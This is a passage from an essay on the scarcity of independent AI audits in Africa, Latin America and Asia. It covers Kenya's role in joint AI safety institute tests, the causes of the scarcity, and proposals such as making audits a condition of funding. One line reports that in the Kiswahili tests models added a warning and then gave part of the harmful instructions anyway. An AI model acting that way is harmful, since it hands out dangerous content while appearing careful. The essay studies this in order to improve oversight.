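| Outsiders, in one case partly Kenya | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| Africans | Outsiders, or no models run | 5 | Partial in three; two only wrote critiques or reviews |
| Africans | Partly Africans | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |

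In one of the projects controlled from outside, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that a Spanish team designed and analysed. The study ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware does not explain why the African hospitals didn't do the analysis. In a locally run project, university researchers in South Africa built and tested a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages using their own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers.

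Three projects by the African research community Masakhane were partly independent of AI companies. Its members designed the tests but ran them on free credits from companies such as OpenAI and Google. For one project, IrokoBench, they had to combine five short-term sources of support. Credits run out, and a company can decline to renew them after an unwelcome result.

The researchers acknowledge that the pattern is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It also depends on how they classify money. They treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control, at least while it lasts, but a company's free credits as only partly so. They still list the infrastructure of the Masakhane projects as external. They rated Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, "high" while it relied on a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. That rating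 is reasonable if the concern is interference, but less so if the concern is whether the work can continue.

Sunbird was free of outside control, but its study lacked a more basic kind of independence that auditors need. The study was a self-assessment, because Sunbird had trained the speech recognition models it evaluated.

### Kenya's part in the joint tests

Kenya is the only African member of an international network of government AI safety institutes. The network has published three joint tests of AI models, and Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten member institutes did in these tests. The report on the first test, from November 2024, names only the three countries that led it, so Kenya's role in that test is unknown.

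In the second, in February 2025, Singapore ran the tests in ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for human reviewers and led the analysis. Kenyan staff reviewed the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the section on that language. They found that models sometimes added a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

Kenya did more in the third test, which examined AI agents in July 2025. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents needed, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity results. Only one other country that wasn't leading the exercise contributed new tasks. Singapore's institute then ran Kenya's tasks and set the rules for scoring them. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests.

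It gained more authority over design between the two exercises but apparently not over infrastructure, although a report may leave out work that a participant did. Canada, a rich country, is not recorded as running models either. Both countries may have agreed to specialise in languages and analysis. But France, South Korea and Australia, the other countries that helped design the third test without leading it, all ran models.

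People who can't run a test also have trouble checking it. In the third exercise, AI models scored many of the answers, and their scores differed from those of human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues observe that the tools worked worst in the languages of people with the least control over them. The second exercise fits this pattern less well, because the automatic scorer did worst on Japanese, where its scores differed from human scores 18.9% of the time, even though Japan helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests.

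### Explanations for the scarcity

**Skills.** Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups, interviewed 20 people who check AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. Dias reports in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* that they lacked affordable training and lost skilled colleagues to richer countries. Some of the missing expertise is knowledge of local conditions. A standard test of bias in language models, written for American conditions, doesn't mention caste. To adapt it, Indian evaluators had to check the questions by hand, have people judge whether the questions made sense in India, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures before testing any models.

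Governments are also short of capacity. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* quotes a description of Latin American AI policy as "mucho plan y poca acción" (much planning and little action).

But the UK's assurance firms have a market even though the government lists a shortage of skills as an obstacle for them too. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that skills follow paid work. They point to the American securities laws of the 1930s, which created the modern financial audit profession because companies needed auditors. That seems right over a decade or two, but it is less help to a ministry that wants an audit next year.

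Testing can be expensive, but few audits of deployed systems need as much as the large comparison of 30 language models that Dias cites, which cost $38,001 in access fees and took about 19,500 hours on specialised processors. The laboratory that examined the Salta predictor worked from a public web page, and Sunbird's speech study used about 20 hours of processor time.

A lack of customers is a more convincing explanation. One of Dias's interviewees said that in developing countries, mainly companies with foreign clients have their AI checked, because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. Brazil's national AI plan sets aside less than 0.5% of its roughly $4.25 billion for oversight, or at most about $21 million through 2028. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for development, and they know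 of none that requires an independent evaluation. They describe their own audits as cheap but don't give prices.

Control of infrastructure explains much of the scarcity of large language model audits outside wealthy countries, because evaluators depend on a company's credits or a partner's platform. It explains little of the scarcity for hospital alerts or welfare scores, because those systems usually use small models and the hard part is getting the data.

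Audits of public systems often depend on whether the government grants access. Telangana's government refused Amnesty International access to its welfare system, and Fundación Karisma had to study Colombia's scheme for classifying poor households without seeing its data or code. Auditors may also not know where to ask for access. In September 2025, Chile's transparency council looked for information about automated systems that affect access to subsidies, benefits and services, and found gaps, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

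Laws meant to protect people can also be an obstacle. A Kenyan research organisation told Partnership on AI that privacy and data-storage rules had led it to use complicated encryption and training methods, when removing people's names might have protected them just as well at much lower cost.

**Lack of legal requirements.** Dias calls regulation one of the main drivers of outside checks, and New York's 116 audits support this. Most developing countries have no law that requires audits. She suggests that some governments may hold back for fear of trade retaliation, since the EU's rules have provoked threats of tariffs and a country that depends on aid would be in a weaker position than the EU. This is a guess, as she doesn't name a government that dropped an audit rule for this reason.

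These explanations apply to different kinds of audit. Platform audits need neither a law nor the company's permission, so their concentration in the United States probably reflects researchers' locations, funding and interests. For public systems, the fact that no one is required to order an audit or give auditors access seems to matter more than a shortage of skills. Each of the Latin American audits began with an institution that chose to pay, a court that could compel disclosure or a developer that had posted its method online. Published audits are also scarce partly because some are kept secret, as with Eticas's two unreleased audits.

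### Making audits a condition of money

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to write independent evaluation into their grants and loans. The evaluation would be more thorough for systems with more power over people, and it would continue after launch. It would measure effects on people as well as the model's performance. The contract would guarantee in advance that the results would be published, and some of the money would go into test data and tools that anyone could reuse.

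Medical publishing offers some precedent. In 2005 medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered beforehand, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Among large publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration became compulsory to 8% afterwards. The researchers who made this comparison call the fall a direct measure of earlier distortion. Other changes in heart research over the same period may have contributed, but a fall of that size suggests that a condition set by gatekeepers can change what gets published.

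Funders have taken small steps. During the pandemic, Eticas screened AI projects that were seeking money from the Inter-American Development Bank, and the bank kept the screening tool for its own use. Internal screening by a funder still differs from an independent audit with published results.

The proposal says the cost of the audit should come out of the budget for deploying the system, but it doesn't say who would choose the auditor. If the ministry or company running the project does the hiring, it has the same power over the auditor that Gujarat's factories had over theirs. The funder could choose and pay the auditor instead, although it also wants its projects to look successful. If several funders paid into a shared pool and someone else assigned the auditors, the arrangement would be closer to what worked in Gujarat.

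Another difficulty is that if every large funder imposed the condition at once, Eticas and established firms from rich countries would be best placed to win the work. The paper says that auditing capacity must be "built and held in the regions where the systems operate". A funder could require a local partner with a real share of the analysis, and phase in the rule as more auditors become available.

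Funding conditions also can't cover systems that governments pay for themselves, which include some of the most powerful systems. The paper suggests using purchasing contracts for these. A ministry that buys software can demand test results, access for auditors and reports of failures before it signs, when the seller is most willing to agree.

### Other remedies

Dias proposes that each country start by working out which AI risks matter most to it, then choose suitable tests, train people, set criteria and cooperate with other countries. A new UN fund for AI could pay for some of the training and computing. Where technical tests are too difficult, she suggests beginning by checking organisations' procedures and their staff's qualifications.

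Auditing procedures first would be cheap and quick, but a government could then certify a ministry's paperwork without testing the system. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness. Starting with procedures is sensible only if the plan includes a date for testing the system.

For the joint tests, Adan and colleagues recommend that each participating institute get direct access to the models for several years, lead at least one part of the work, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tests afterwards. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a mandate for several years, so, judging by the public record, it mainly lacks dedicated computing power. Having that computing power would make Kenya a more independent tester of frontier models, but wouldn't by itself give anyone access to a Kenyan ministry's files.

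Auditors need a right to information. A public register of algorithms, like the one GobLab maintains in Chile, at least lets them see which systems exist. A law could also require that high-stakes systems be open to outside examination. A bill before Brazil's Congress would require risk and impact assessments for some AI systems and let regulators accredit the assessors. New York's experience suggests that such a law should also list the systems it covers, set rules for data quality, and require an agency to look for missing audits without waiting for complaints.
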